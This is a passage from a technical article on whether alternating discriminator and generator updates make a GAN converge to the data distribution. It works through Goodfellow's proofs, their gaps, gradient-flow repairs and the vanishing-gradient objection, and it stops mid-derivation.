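# Do alternating discriminator and generator updates make a GAN converge to the data distribution?

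## The two networks, the value function and the alternating algorithm

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method for producing new data, most often images, that resemble existing examples. It consists of two neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator estimates how likely a sample is to be real and not generated. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to tell real and generated samples apart better and adjusting the generator to raise the discriminator's estimate for generated samples. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and argued that under ideal conditions the generator ends up reproducing the distribution of the real data exactly. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how much of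 that argument applies to the training procedure used in practice.

The theory treats real images as draws from a fixed probability distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$, which gives high density to plausible images and almost none to random pixels. Nobody can write down a formula for this distribution, but a training set is a finite sample from it.

### The value function

The generator $G$ takes a vector $z$ of random numbers, drawn from a simple distribution $p_z$ such as a Gaussian, and computes a sample $G(z)$. The distribution of these samples is called $p_g$. The generator provides samples from $p_g$ but no formula for the density of any particular image, so we cannot compare $p_g$ with $p_{\text{data}}$ directly. The second network is a classifier, so it can compare the two distributions using only samples from each.

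The discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$ and returns a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is real when half of all inputs are. The value function scores these estimates:

$$V(G, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real }x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise }z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, over real samples $x$ from $p_{\text{data}}$ in the first term and over noise vectors $z$ from $p_z$, and so over generated samples, in the second. Both logarithms are at most zero, so the maximum is $V = 0$, which a discriminator reaches by giving 1 to every real sample and 0 to every generated one. A discriminator that gives 0.9 to real samples and 0.1 to generated ones scores $2\log 0.9 \approx -0.21$. One that gives ½ to every sample scores $-\log 4 \approx -1.39$ whatever the generator does.

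The discriminator maximises $V$ and the generator minimises it, which makes this a zero-sum game with the objective

$$\min_G \max_D V(G, D).$$

The order of the two optimizations matters. The minimax problem first maximizes $V$ over all discriminators for each possible generator, then selects the generator for which that maximum is lowest. For a given generator, the optimal discriminator is $D^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$. If an image is three times as likely under the data distribution as under the generator, $D^*$ equals 0.75.

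### Algorithm 1

Nobody can carry out the inner maximisation exactly, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a loop that uses minibatches, small random batches of $m$ samples whose averages approximate the averages in $V$. One pass of their Algorithm 1 runs as follows.

1. Draw $m$ noise vectors from $p_z$ and pass them through the generator. (The printed algorithm has $p_g(z)$ here, a slip for $p_z(z)$.)
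2. Draw $m$ real examples.
3. Compute the average of $\log D(x) + \log(1 - D(G(z)))$ over the batch, and move the discriminator's weights one small step up its gradient, the direction in which this average rises fastest. The generator's weights stay put.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3, with fresh samples each time, until the discriminator has taken $k$ steps.
5. Draw $m$ new noise vectors and move the generator's weights one step down the gradient of the average of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. Now the discriminator's weights stay put, at the values step 4 left them with.

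Step 5 does not use real examples. The generator's gradient is computed by the chain rule through the discriminator, so the generator learns about the data only through the slope of $D$ at the generated samples. A sample where $D$ is flat contributes nothing to the gradient.

These updates are alternating because the generator's step uses the discriminator's newest weights. Simultaneous updates compute both networks' steps from the same old weights and then apply them. Writers on GANs often don't distinguish between the two. Goodfellow's own *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the standard procedure as simultaneous, with one step for each network.

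The ideal argument requires an optimal discriminator, which would mean a very large $k$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that training the discriminator to completion in every cycle would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would lead to overfitting, since a large enough network can memorise the training images and classify everything else as fake. Faster hardware would solve only the first problem, because a discriminator trained to completion on a finite set is optimal for the training images rather than for the data distribution they came from.

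"Generative Adversarial Nets" instead trains the discriminator for only a few steps in each cycle. According to the paper, the discriminator stays near its optimal solution if $G$ changes slowly enough. The paper compares this to a way of training Boltzmann machines, an older family of generative models, in which a chain of samples carries over between learning steps instead of restarting. It also warns that too many generator steps without updating the discriminator can make $G$ map many different noise vectors to the same output, a failure now known as mode collapse.

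The experiments in *Generative Adversarial Nets* used $k = 1$, the setting that requires the least computation. The paper reports samples and likelihood estimates from those runs but does not measure how far $D$ was from $D^*$. It also does not quantify how slowly $G$ must change for $D$ to stay near $D^*$.

The choice of $k$ can matter a great deal. In *Deciding When to Switch*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with $k$ fixed at either 1 or 5. They measured Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images; lower is better. Averaged over five runs, the FID was 83.4 with one discriminator step per generator step and 17.5 with five. Every run had 100,000 generator updates, so the runs with $k = 5$ also had five times as much discriminator training, and FID does not measure how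 close $D$ was to $D^*$. Goodfellow writes in his tutorial that $k > 1$ does not usually bring a clear improvement. The two findings need not conflict, because he was generalising over the networks of 2016, while Kim and colleagues tested a design that practitioners typically train with several discriminator steps per generator step.

### Two losses for the generator

Step 5 uses the minimax loss: the generator minimises $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$, the term of $V$ that depends on the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the samples are poor early in training, so the discriminator rejects them with confidence and the loss goes flat when the generator has most to learn. They proposed that the generator instead maximise $\log D(G(z))$, an objective now called the non-saturating loss.

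The discriminator converts a raw score, the logit $f$, into a probability, $D = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$. Under the minimax loss, each generated sample moves in the direction that raises $f$, with strength $D$. Under the non-saturating loss it moves in the same direction with strength $1 - D$, as the derivation in *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) confirms. For a sample with $D = 0.01$, the strengths are 0.01 and 0.99. The two strengths are equal when $D = ½$. The choice of loss therefore changes only the size of the push on a single sample, but across a batch it changes which samples dominate, from those that already pass as real under the minimax loss to those that don't under the non-saturating loss.

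The theory concerns the minimax loss, but most practice has used the non-saturating loss, starting with the 2014 paper that introduced GANs. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) examined the code behind that paper and found that the published experiment settings used the non-saturating loss, so the game in the 2014 experiments was different from the one in the theorem.

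Goodfellow and colleagues argued that both losses share the same fixed point, and at the ideal solution this is plainly right, since a discriminator that answers ½ everywhere has no slope to pass on. Away from that point the equivalence fails. The non-saturating game is not zero-sum, and no single value function describes it. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out which quantity its gradient lowers when the discriminator is optimal:

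$$\mathrm{KL}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is an asymmetric measure of how far one distribution is from another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a related symmetric measure that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. When the discriminator is optimal, training the generator on the minimax loss lowers the JSD. Here the JSD has a minus sign, so that part of the update pushes the distributions apart.

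Papers name the GAN losses inconsistently. Fedus and colleagues complained that critics of the "standard GAN" often meant the minimax version, which hardly anyone used, while Kim and colleagues, nine years later, use "original GAN objective" for the non-saturating one. Some of the strongest recent systems use a relativistic loss, which scores a generated sample by the difference between its logit and a real sample's. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss to train an image generator, and *VDOT++* (2026) applies it to video. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the relativistic loss and still alternates the updates.

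### Density space and parameter space

Goodfellow and colleagues proved their convergence result for updates made directly to $p_g$ (updates in density space), as though one could freely raise the density at one image and lower it at another. Algorithm 1 works in parameter space, changing $p_g$ only by updating the generator's weights.

For a fixed discriminator, $V$ is linear in $p_g$ and therefore convex, so every local minimum is global. As a function of the generator's weights, $V$ can have local minima that are not global. Suppose the data form two clusters on a line, at 0 and 2, and the generator has a single weight $\theta$ and always outputs $\theta$, which is currently 0. The discriminator's output peaks at both clusters, with 0.5 at 0 and 0.6 at 2, and is 0.01 at the midpoint. If $p_g$ could be changed directly, moving a little probability from 0 to 2 would lower the loss. But gradient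 descent changes $\theta$ gradually, and to reach 2 it would have to pass through 1, where the minimax loss is $-0.01$, compared with $-0.69$ at 0, so $\theta$ stays at 0.

A real generator has millions of weights and many more routes, so the example shows only that the guarantee does not carry over. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded this, noting that a multilayer network introduces multiple critical points in parameter space, but they defended using one because it performs well. Huang and colleagues describe the gap between theory and practice differently. They argue that practical training pushes generated samples across the discriminator's decision boundary, which is harder than reshaping a density.

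### What "converges" can mean

Claims about GAN convergence use the word in at least five senses.

1. $p_g$ tends to $p_{\text{data}}$. The 2014 proof concerns this sense.
2. The weights settle. The last iterate, meaning the final weights that training reaches, stops moving.
3. The weights settle provided that training starts close enough to a solution. This is local convergence.
4. The weights keep moving, but the average iterate, the mean of all the weights visited on the way, settles.
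5. The weights come to rest at a stationary point, where neither network has a gradient to follow, and $p_g$ there need not match the data.

A generator can keep changing even after it produces the right distribution. If the noise is symmetric around zero, $G(z)$ and $G(-z)$ are different networks that produce the same distribution. Lin and colleagues note that infinitely many maps from noise to data are equivalent in this way, and they attribute the generator's continual drift during training to this freedom.

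Most proofs about parameter space establish local convergence, which is a modest result. Huang and colleagues prove it for their own loss but remark that the weights are very unlikely to be near the solution early in training.

The fourth sense of convergence comes from games such as one where the first player changes $x$ to lower $xy$ and the second changes $y$ to raise it. With very small steps, the pair circles the solution at $(0, 0)$ forever, but its average over each lap is exactly $(0, 0)$. This is less reassuring for a GAN, because a network with averaged weights does not produce the average of the distributions generated during training.

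If the discriminator is flat wherever generated samples fall, the generator gets no gradient and stops updating, however bad its samples are. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) states that a fully converged GAN with sufficiently expressive networks can match the data distribution exactly. That holds if "converged" means that the game has reached its ideal equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, but it does not follow just because the weights have stopped changing.

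### Three positions

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that with an optimal discriminator, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so small improvements to $p_g$ bring it to $p_{\text{data}}$, and that alternating updates approximate this process well enough. Arjovsky and Bottou accept the calculation but argue that the generator's updates get worse as $D$ approaches $D^*$, because real and generated images occupy such thin regions of the space of all images that an optimal discriminator separates them perfectly and its output becomes flat. Others treat training as a game in which each network's update changes the other's problem, so the two may circle a solution without reaching it. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) takes this view, and *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves that simultaneous updates with the non-saturating loss fail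 to converge even locally on a toy GAN with one weight in each network. Fedus and colleagues also treat training as a game, but argue that it can approach equilibrium without lowering any particular divergence at each step.

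## The argument that an optimal discriminator leads the generator to the data distribution

Goodfellow and colleagues argued for convergence in three steps. Proposition 1 gives the best discriminator for any given generator. Theorem 1 shows that the generator does best against such discriminators only when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. Both are short calculations, and other authors have since proved them in more general form. The convergence claim is Proposition 2, which states that alternating updates bring $p_g$ to $p_{\text{data}}$. Its published proof is one paragraph long and has gaps.

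### The best discriminator at each point

The second term of $V$ averages over noise vectors. Since $G(z)$ for random $z$ is a draw from $p_g$, the average can run over samples instead, and the value function becomes a single integral:

$$V(G, D) = \int \big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))\,\big]\,dx$$

The number $D(x)$ appears only in the integrand at that same $x$. A discriminator that can take any value at any point therefore faces a separate little problem at each one. It must choose $y$ between 0 and 1 to maximise $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$, where $a = p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $b = p_g(x)$. The derivative, $a/y - b/(1-y)$, is zero only at $y = a/(a+b)$. The function curves downwards everywhere, so this point is the maximum, and

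$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If half of all inputs are real, $D^*(x)$ is the probability that an input with value $x$ is real. Where both densities are zero, the value of $D(x)$ makes no difference, and Goodfellow and colleagues leave it unspecified.

The argument so far requires a discriminator that can set its value at each point independently, which no network with shared weights can do exactly. It also requires both distributions to have densities, but the data distribution has none if real images lie on a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all images.

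Suppose that only two images, A and B, can occur. The data contain them equally often, so $p_{\text{data}} = (0.5, 0.5)$, while the generator produces A nine times out of ten, so $p_g = (0.9, 0.1)$. Then $D^*(A) = 0.5/1.4 = 0.357$ and $D^*(B) = 0.5/0.6 = 0.833$. The optimal discriminator rates A as more likely generated than real because the generator produces A more often than it occurs in the data.

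### What the generator is left to minimise

Write $C(G)$ for the value of $V$ once the discriminator is optimal. Substituting $D^*$, and writing $s(x)$ for the sum of the two densities at $x$, gives

$$C(G) = \int \Big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{s(x)} + p_g(x)\log\frac{p_g(x)}{s(x)}\,\Big]\,dx.$$

Each density integrates to 1, so $s$ integrates to 2. Halving it gives a proper density, $m = (p_{\text{data}} + p_g)/2$, the distribution of a sample that is equally likely to be real or generated. The halving takes $\log 2$ out of each term, and what remains is two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

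$$C(G) = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$$

The last equality follows from the definition of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is half the sum of those two terms. Since the JSD is positive unless the distributions are equal, $C$ reaches its minimum, $-\log 4 \approx -1.386$, only when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. The JSD cannot exceed $\log 2$, so $C$ cannot exceed 0, the score of a discriminator that assigns probability 1 to the correct label for every sample.

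In the two-image example,

$$C = 0.5\log 0.357 + 0.5\log 0.833 + 0.9\log 0.643 + 0.1\log 0.167 = -1.183,$$

which corresponds to a JSD of 0.102.

Theorem 1 still holds when stated more rigorously or with weaker assumptions. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) lists the assumptions and proves equality "almost everywhere", meaning except on a set too small to affect any probability. *A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (Wang, 2020) does not require the distributions to have densities and still finds the solution at equal distributions, with $D = ½$ wherever the data are. If the generator cannot produce $p_{\text{data}}$, its optimum is the distribution closest to $p_{\text{data}}$ in JSD among those it can produce. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) gives conditions under which the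 closest density is unique.

This argument does not involve training. Theorem 1 identifies the global minimum of the generator's objective, and a separate argument has to show that the updates converge to it.

### The proof of Proposition 2

By Proposition 2, $p_g$ converges to $p_{\text{data}}$ if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum in every cycle, and each update of $p_g$ improves $C$. The proof relies on the shape of $C$ as a function of $p_g$.

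The argument starts by holding the discriminator fixed and varying only $p_g$. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, explains why the value is then convex in $p_g$. The real-data term does not involve $p_g$, and the generated term is an average over $p_g$, so it is linear in $p_g$. For any fixed discriminator, the value is a straight line when plotted against the generator's probability of producing A.

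For each $p_g$, $C$ is the highest value that any discriminator achieves, so its graph is the upper edge of all those straight lines. Such an edge can bend only upwards, so $C$ is convex. More generally, the supremum of any family of convex functions is convex.

The next sentence of the proof concerns the slope of the line for $D^*$. This line touches the upper edge at the current $p_g$ and lies on or below it everywhere else. That makes it a supporting line, and its slope is a subgradient of $C$, which generalises the derivative to functions that may have corners. In the example, the line for $D^* = (0.357, 0.833)$ and $C$ are both $-1.183$ at $(0.9, 0.1)$. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ the line is at $-1.723$, below $C$ at $-1.386$.

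The generator's update can treat the optimal discriminator $D^*$ as a constant, even though $D^*$ changes with $p_g$. When we differentiate $C$ with respect to $p_g$, the terms from the change in $D^*$ cancel, leaving a slope of $\log(1 - D^*(x))$ at each $x$. A gradient step against the optimal discriminator is therefore a gradient step on the JSD, up to a factor of 2.

The slopes for the two images are $\log 0.643 = -0.442$ at A and $\log 0.167 = -1.792$ at B. Subtracting their average keeps the probabilities summing to 1 and leaves $+0.675$ and $-0.675$. A step of size 0.1 moves the generator from $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.8325, 0.1675)$, and once the discriminator is optimal again, $C$ has fallen from $-1.183$ to $-1.258$. After ten such steps the generator is at $(0.612, 0.388)$ and $C$ is $-1.374$. Near the solution, each step removes about a tenth of the remaining error.

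The proof then concludes that, since $C$ is convex and has a single minimum, sufficiently small updates of $p_g$ converge to it.

### Where the proof falls short

That conclusion does not follow from the conditions in the proposition. Suppose the generator starts at $(0.9, 0.1)$ again, and successive updates take its probability of A to 0.8, 0.75, 0.725 and so on, halving the distance to 0.7 each time. Suppose also that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every update. The criterion improves from $-1.183$ to $-1.285$, $-1.319$, $-1.332$ and so on, so all the conditions hold. But the generator converges to $(0.7, 0.3)$, where $C$ is $-1.344$, rather than to the data distribution, so the proposition is false if read literally.

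The last sentence of the proof requires small updates, but that doesn't help here, because the updates in this example stall by being too small. A condition on step sizes would help. The standard one for a convex function lets the steps shrink towards zero but requires their sum to be infinite, so that the generator can always cover the remaining distance.

Steps can also be too large. In the two-image game, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies a small error by about $1 - \eta$, so a step larger than 2 ends farther from the solution than it started. For example, a step of size 2.5 goes from $(0.51, 0.49)$ to $(0.485, 0.515)$. The safe size depends on the curvature of $C$, which at a point is $p_{\text{data}}/\big(p_g(p_g + p_{\text{data}})\big)$. With $p_{\text{data}} = 0.5$, this is 1 when $p_g = 0.5$ and 98 when $p_g = 0.01$. A density over all possible images gets arbitrarily close to zero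 somewhere, so no fixed step size satisfies the textbook condition.

The update must also keep $p_g$ a probability distribution. Since $\log(1 - D^*)$ is negative wherever real data can occur, a plain gradient step raises the density at every such point. Without the subtraction above, the step of size 0.1 would have given $(0.944, 0.279)$, which sums to 1.22. With the subtraction but a step of 1.5, the probability of A would have been $-0.11$. These errors are easy to correct by hand with two images, but on an unbounded space there is no average slope to subtract, because subtracting even a tiny constant from the density everywhere removes an infinite amount of probability.

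The argument also depends on which criterion the generator update has to improve. In Wang's restatement of Proposition 2, the generator improves $V$ while the newly trained discriminator is held fixed, whereas the original refers to $C$, in which the discriminator adapts. Barnett proves that, on a closed and bounded data space, the best generator against a fixed continuous discriminator sends every noise vector to the single point that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. In the example, this generator produces only B. $V$ against the fixed discriminator improves from $-1.183$ to $-2.398$, but once the discriminator adapts, $C$ has risen to $-0.955$. The new optimal discriminator assigns A probability 1 of being real, so the next generator produces only A. The generator then alternates between A and B forever, even though the discriminator is optimal in every cycle.

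Wang guards against this by having $p_g$ change only "a little bit" per cycle. He also says the proposition "is not rigorous" and calls it a heuristic justification for the algorithm. Carbone (2024), in *Hitchhiker's guide on the relation of Energy-Based Models with other generative models*, is less careful. He restates the proposition as a theorem and omits the proof for brevity, though he notes that the problem stops being convex once one optimises weights.

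These gaps can all be repaired, and the central idea is sound. The JSD is convex in $p_g$, its only minimum is at the data distribution, and an optimal discriminator supplies the JSD's gradient. The paragraph lacks a precise description of the path that $p_g$ takes and a proof that the path doesn't stall.

### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

*GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (Huang and Zhang, 2022) supplies both, for a different kind of update. A step in Proposition 2 changes how much probability each image has, so probability vanishes at one image and reappears at another. In Huang and Zhang's update, each generated sample instead moves continuously through the data space, and $p_g$ changes as the samples move. Total probability therefore stays at 1, and no density can become negative.

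The direction of travel comes from the same function as before. The slope of the JSD with respect to $p_g$ is $½\log(1 - D^*)$ plus a constant. Huang and Zhang treat this as a landscape in which each sample rolls downhill. If $Y_t$ is the position of a sample at time $t$, then

$$\frac{dY_t}{dt} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\log\big(1 - D^*_t(Y_t)\big) = \frac{\nabla D^*_t(Y_t)}{2\,\big(1 - D^*_t(Y_t)\big)},$$

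where $D^*_t$ is the optimal discriminator for the samples as they are distributed at time $t$. Every sample moves towards higher $D^*$, and since $D^*_t$ depends on where all the other samples are, the samples influence one another.

Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generator's samples follow one with mean 1 and standard deviation ½. At the start, samples at 0, 1 and 2 have velocities $-1.57$, $-0.12$ and $+0.33$ respectively. The sample at 2 moves away from the centre of the data because the generator's distribution is too narrow as well as off-centre. Generated samples thin out faster than real ones to the right of 2, so the generator has to place more samples there. Overall, the generated samples shift left and spread out at the same time.

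Huang and Zhang's main result (Theorem 7) is that this flow exists and that the distribution of $Y_t$ converges to the data distribution as $t$ goes to infinity. Convergence here means that the total absolute difference between the two densities tends to zero, which is equivalent to the JSD tending to zero.

The proof tracks the ratio $v = p_g/p_{\text{data}}$, which should end up equal to 1 everywhere. Under the flow, this ratio obeys an equation much like the one for heat spreading through a material:

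$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta + \nabla\log p_{\text{data}}\cdot\nabla\big)\log(1+v)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the Laplacian, the operator that drives diffusion. The flow evens out $v$ the way heat diffusion evens out temperature. Most of the paper deals with the existence and uniqueness of the solution, but the convergence step is short.

1. The JSD never rises along the flow.
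2. The squared slope of $v$, averaged over the data and added up over all time, is finite. So there must be a sequence of ever later times at which the slope tends to zero.
3. At those times $v$ approaches a constant. Its average over the data is always 1, because $p_g$ integrates to 1, so the constant is 1 and $p_g$ approaches $p_{\text{data}}$.
4. The JSD therefore tends to zero along that sequence, and since it never rises, it tends to zero altogether.

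Step 2 fills the gap in Proposition 2. The flow keeps moving as long as the ratio has any slope, and a ratio without slope means that the distributions match, so the flow can't stop above the minimum.

The guarantee assumes that the data density is positive everywhere, that its logarithm is bounded on any bounded region, and that its Fisher information, the average squared slope of that logarithm, is finite. A Gaussian meets these conditions, but a uniform distribution on a box does not, and strictly speaking neither does any collection of images whose pixel values have a maximum. Adding a little Gaussian noise to such data would give a density that meets them.

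The generator's initial density must also be at most some fixed multiple $\beta$ of the data density. With standard Gaussian data, even the same Gaussian shifted by one unit violates this condition, because the ratio of the two densities is $e^{x - 1/2}$, which grows without limit as $x$ increases. The narrow Gaussian in the example satisfies it with $\beta \approx 3.9$. Huang and Zhang note that any bounded density that is zero outside a bounded region also satisfies it.

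The flow preserves the bound $p_g \le \beta\,p_{\text{data}}$ at all later times, so $D^*$ is always at least $1/(1+\beta)$ everywhere. With $\beta = 3.9$, the optimal discriminator gives every sample at least a 20% chance of being real. The theorem therefore covers only cases in which the generator never produces a sample that the optimal discriminator could reject with near certainty. It doesn't answer Arjovsky and Bottou's objection, which concerns the opposite case.

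The generator's distribution also needs a density. Wang points out that $G(z)$ can have one only if the noise has at least as many dimensions as the data. Huang and Zhang's algorithm allows noise with fewer dimensions, which most image generators use, and in that case the density in their equation does not exist.

Theorem 7 also does not give a rate of convergence. When $v$ is close to 1, $\log(1+v)$ is nearly linear and the equation reduces to that of Langevin dynamics, a well-known random process, running at a quarter of its usual speed. Carbone observes that the data distribution is the only stationary distribution of Langevin dynamics, but that the time to reach it depends heavily on the data and can be very long when they form well-separated clusters. The same should be true of the GAN flow, at least in its final stage, so a generator that followed the flow perfectly could still take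 impractically long to get the proportions of two distant clusters right.

### Proposition 8 and the accuracy of the discriminator

To connect the flow with actual training, Huang and Zhang give an algorithm that simulates the flow with two networks. Each round has three parts.

1. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, exactly as in Algorithm 1.
2. Draw noise vectors, compute the samples $G(z^{(i)})$, and move each one a short way along the flow, to $y^{(i)} = G(z^{(i)}) + \varepsilon\,\dfrac{\nabla D}{2(1-D)}$, with $D$ and its gradient taken at $G(z^{(i)})$.
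3. Take a gradient step on the generator's weights to reduce the mean squared distance between $G(z^{(i)})$ and $y^{(i)}$, holding the moved points still.

Their Proposition 8 shows that this is equivalent to Algorithm 1 of Goodfellow and colleagues, up to the learning rates. In the proof, the gradient of the squared distance is twice the gap between $G(z^{(i)})$ and $y^{(i)}$, multiplied by the derivative of $G$ with respect to its weights. Substituting the gap from part 2 cancels the factor of 2 and leaves $\varepsilon$ times the gradient of $\log(1 - D(G(z^{(i)})))$, which is the minimax update.

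Huang and Zhang conclude from this that the unmodified GAN algorithm already computes a gradient flow. They treat the two networks as partners, with a navigator that travels towards the data and a calibrator that works out the direction at each step. Yi, Zhu and Liu (2023), in *MonoFlow*, also analyse GANs as flows of samples, but they argue that the usual account, in which the discriminator estimates a divergence and the generator minimises it, is inconsistent with the algorithms used in practice.

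The proof of Proposition 8 never uses the optimality of $D$, so the calculation holds for any differentiable discriminator. If $D$ is ½ everywhere, then $\nabla D = 0$, the moved points coincide with the original ones, and neither algorithm changes the generator. The algorithms are still equivalent, but the true flow would move the samples unless $p_g$ already matched the data. A discriminator that rated samples backwards would send them away from the data in both algorithms.

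So Proposition 8 shows that two training procedures are the same, but either one follows the flow of Theorem 7 only under the separate assumption that $D$ is close to $D^*$. Huang and Zhang's algorithm takes one discriminator step per round. They note that $D^*$ can be approximated by sampling, since it maximises $V$, but they prove no bound on the error after one step or on how such errors accumulate. Like the 2014 argument, their result requires the discriminator to stay close to optimal as the generator changes.

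Their theorem is also about continuous time, while the algorithm moves in steps of length proportional to $\varepsilon$. Malik and Huang (2024), in *A Differential Equation Approach for Wasserstein GANs and Beyond*, study the effect of finite steps in a related model, the Wasserstein GAN. It replaces the discriminator with a critic, whose slope is at most 1 and whose output estimates how far probability has to travel to turn $p_g$ into $p_{\text{data}}$. Malik and Huang prove that, as the steps shrink along a suitable sequence of sizes, the stepwise version approaches a well-defined continuous path. The same proof works if any other function with slope at most 1 replaces the ideal critic, so the result establishes stability but cannot by itself show that the path ends at the data distribution.

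### The generator step as a least-squares fit

Huang and Zhang's most practical finding, in part 3 of their algorithm, is that the ordinary GAN generator update is one step of a least-squares regression. In this regression, the generator learns to send each noise vector to the place where the flow would carry its sample. This isn't apparent from the usual formula for the loss.

They argue that the regression can make GANs diverge even when the points move in the right direction. Squared error penalizes the distance between each output and the moved point paired with its noise vector, but convergence only requires the outputs as a group to have the same distribution as the moved points. When $p_g$ is far from the data, the flow can be fast and carry the points a long way. The fit may then stop near a local minimum or saddle point of the squared error in the weights, leaving the outputs at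 intermediate places that resemble neither the old samples nor the new ones. The generator is then off the path that Theorem 7 describes. The next round starts from there and can fail in the same way, so training may keep producing wrong distributions indefinitely.

Their evidence is a diagram with six points on a line, not a trained network. The explanation also fits the algorithm imperfectly. The algorithm takes a single gradient step on the squared error and then computes new targets, so the fit has no time to settle in a local minimum. But a single step certainly makes each sample's movement depend on the others, because they share weights. For example, if a generator with one weight $\theta$ outputs $\theta + z$, and a batch lands on 0, 1 and 2 in the Gaussian example above, the flow gives these samples velocities of $-1.57$, $-0.12$ and $+0.33$. The regression can only shift all three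 equally, by an amount proportional to their average velocity, $-0.45$, so the sample at 2 moves left even though the flow would move it right.

The strict pairwise comparison does no harm if the fit is exact, because outputs that match their targets one by one also match them as a group. The remedy could therefore be either to compare groups or to fit the pairs better. Huang and Zhang proposed comparing groups but left this to future work. The follow-up papers kept the squared error and minimized it for longer. *Generative Modeling by Minimizing the Wasserstein-2 Loss* (2024) keeps the moved points fixed and takes up to $K$ generator steps towards them before computing new ones, on the grounds that the generator should represent the new distribution accurately before the flow continues.

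Malik and Huang tested the same device for Wasserstein GANs, where $K = 1$ is the standard algorithm. They compared $K$ of 1, 3, 5 and 10 on two-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians, two handwritten-digit datasets and CIFAR-10. Training with $K > 1$ converged significantly faster than the standard algorithm and gave better results on every dataset. Beyond some value of $K$ the results got worse, which they suggest may be overfitting. The improvement with $K > 1$ supports the idea that a single regression step follows the flow poorly, although the experiments concern the Wasserstein flow, not the JSD flow of Theorem 7.

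Repeating the ordinary generator update several times did not bring the same benefit, and could make training much worse. The two procedures take the same first step but differ after that. A sample with a fixed target stops moving once it reaches the target, whereas repeated updates against a fixed critic keep pushing the sample towards wherever the critic's output is highest. Barnett's result about fixed discriminators shows that the generator then ends up mapping every noise vector to the same point.

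Regression onto moved samples has since become a training method of its own. *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (2026) describes drifting models alongside GANs. In a drifting model, the generator is trained to match its own outputs plus a displacement, with these targets held fixed. The basic version computes the displacement directly from batches of real and generated samples, so it has no discriminator to keep near its optimum.

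## The argument that an optimal discriminator stops the generator from learning

Arjovsky and Bottou observed that extra discriminator training hurt the generator under both the minimax loss and the non-saturating loss. The argument of Goodfellow and colleagues implies that it can only help, because it brings the generator's gradient closer to the gradient of the JSD. Arjovsky and Bottou attribute the harm to the JSD almost always being at its maximum for images, where its gradient is zero.

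### Thin surfaces and a perfect discriminator

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, while a generator's input noise vector often has only about 100. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the usual kinds of network cannot produce a set of outputs with more dimensions than the noise. A network built from rectifiers, units that switch between two straight-line responses, is a linear map plus a constant wherever none of its units switches. There are finitely many such regions of noise space, and the outputs from each form a flat piece of at most 100 dimensions. The images that the generator can produce therefore fill no volume in the space of images. There is no such proof for real images, but Arjovsky and Bottou cite evidence that they also concentrate near a low-dimensional surface.

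Two thin surfaces usually meet only where they cross, as two curves in a plane cross at isolated points and two sheets in a room cross along a line. If each distribution spreads smoothly over its own surface, the points where the surfaces cross have probability zero under both distributions. Surfaces could match along a whole stretch, but an arbitrarily small random shift of each one removes any such match with probability 1.

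A perfect discriminator then exists, and it is easiest to construct when the surfaces do not touch. Let $\delta$ be the distance between them, and set $D^*$ to 1 within $\delta/3$ of the data and to 0 within $\delta/3$ of the generated samples, with a smooth change in between. This discriminator classifies every sample correctly, so $V = 0$, its maximum, and the JSD equals $\log 2$ however close the surfaces are. It is also constant around every sample, so its gradient there is zero. Any other differentiable perfect discriminator also has zero gradient at the generated samples, because it equals 0 there and cannot go lower.

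No trained network reaches $D^*$ exactly, so Arjovsky and Bottou also bounded the gradient for discriminators that come close. Suppose $D$ differs from $D^*$ by less than $\varepsilon$ everywhere, counting both its value and its slope. At a generated sample, $1 - D$ is then above $1 - \varepsilon$ and the slope of $D$ is below $\varepsilon$. The chain rule multiplies the ratio of the two by the sensitivity of the generator's output to its weights, whose root mean square is at most some number $M$. The result is

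$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]\big\| < M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

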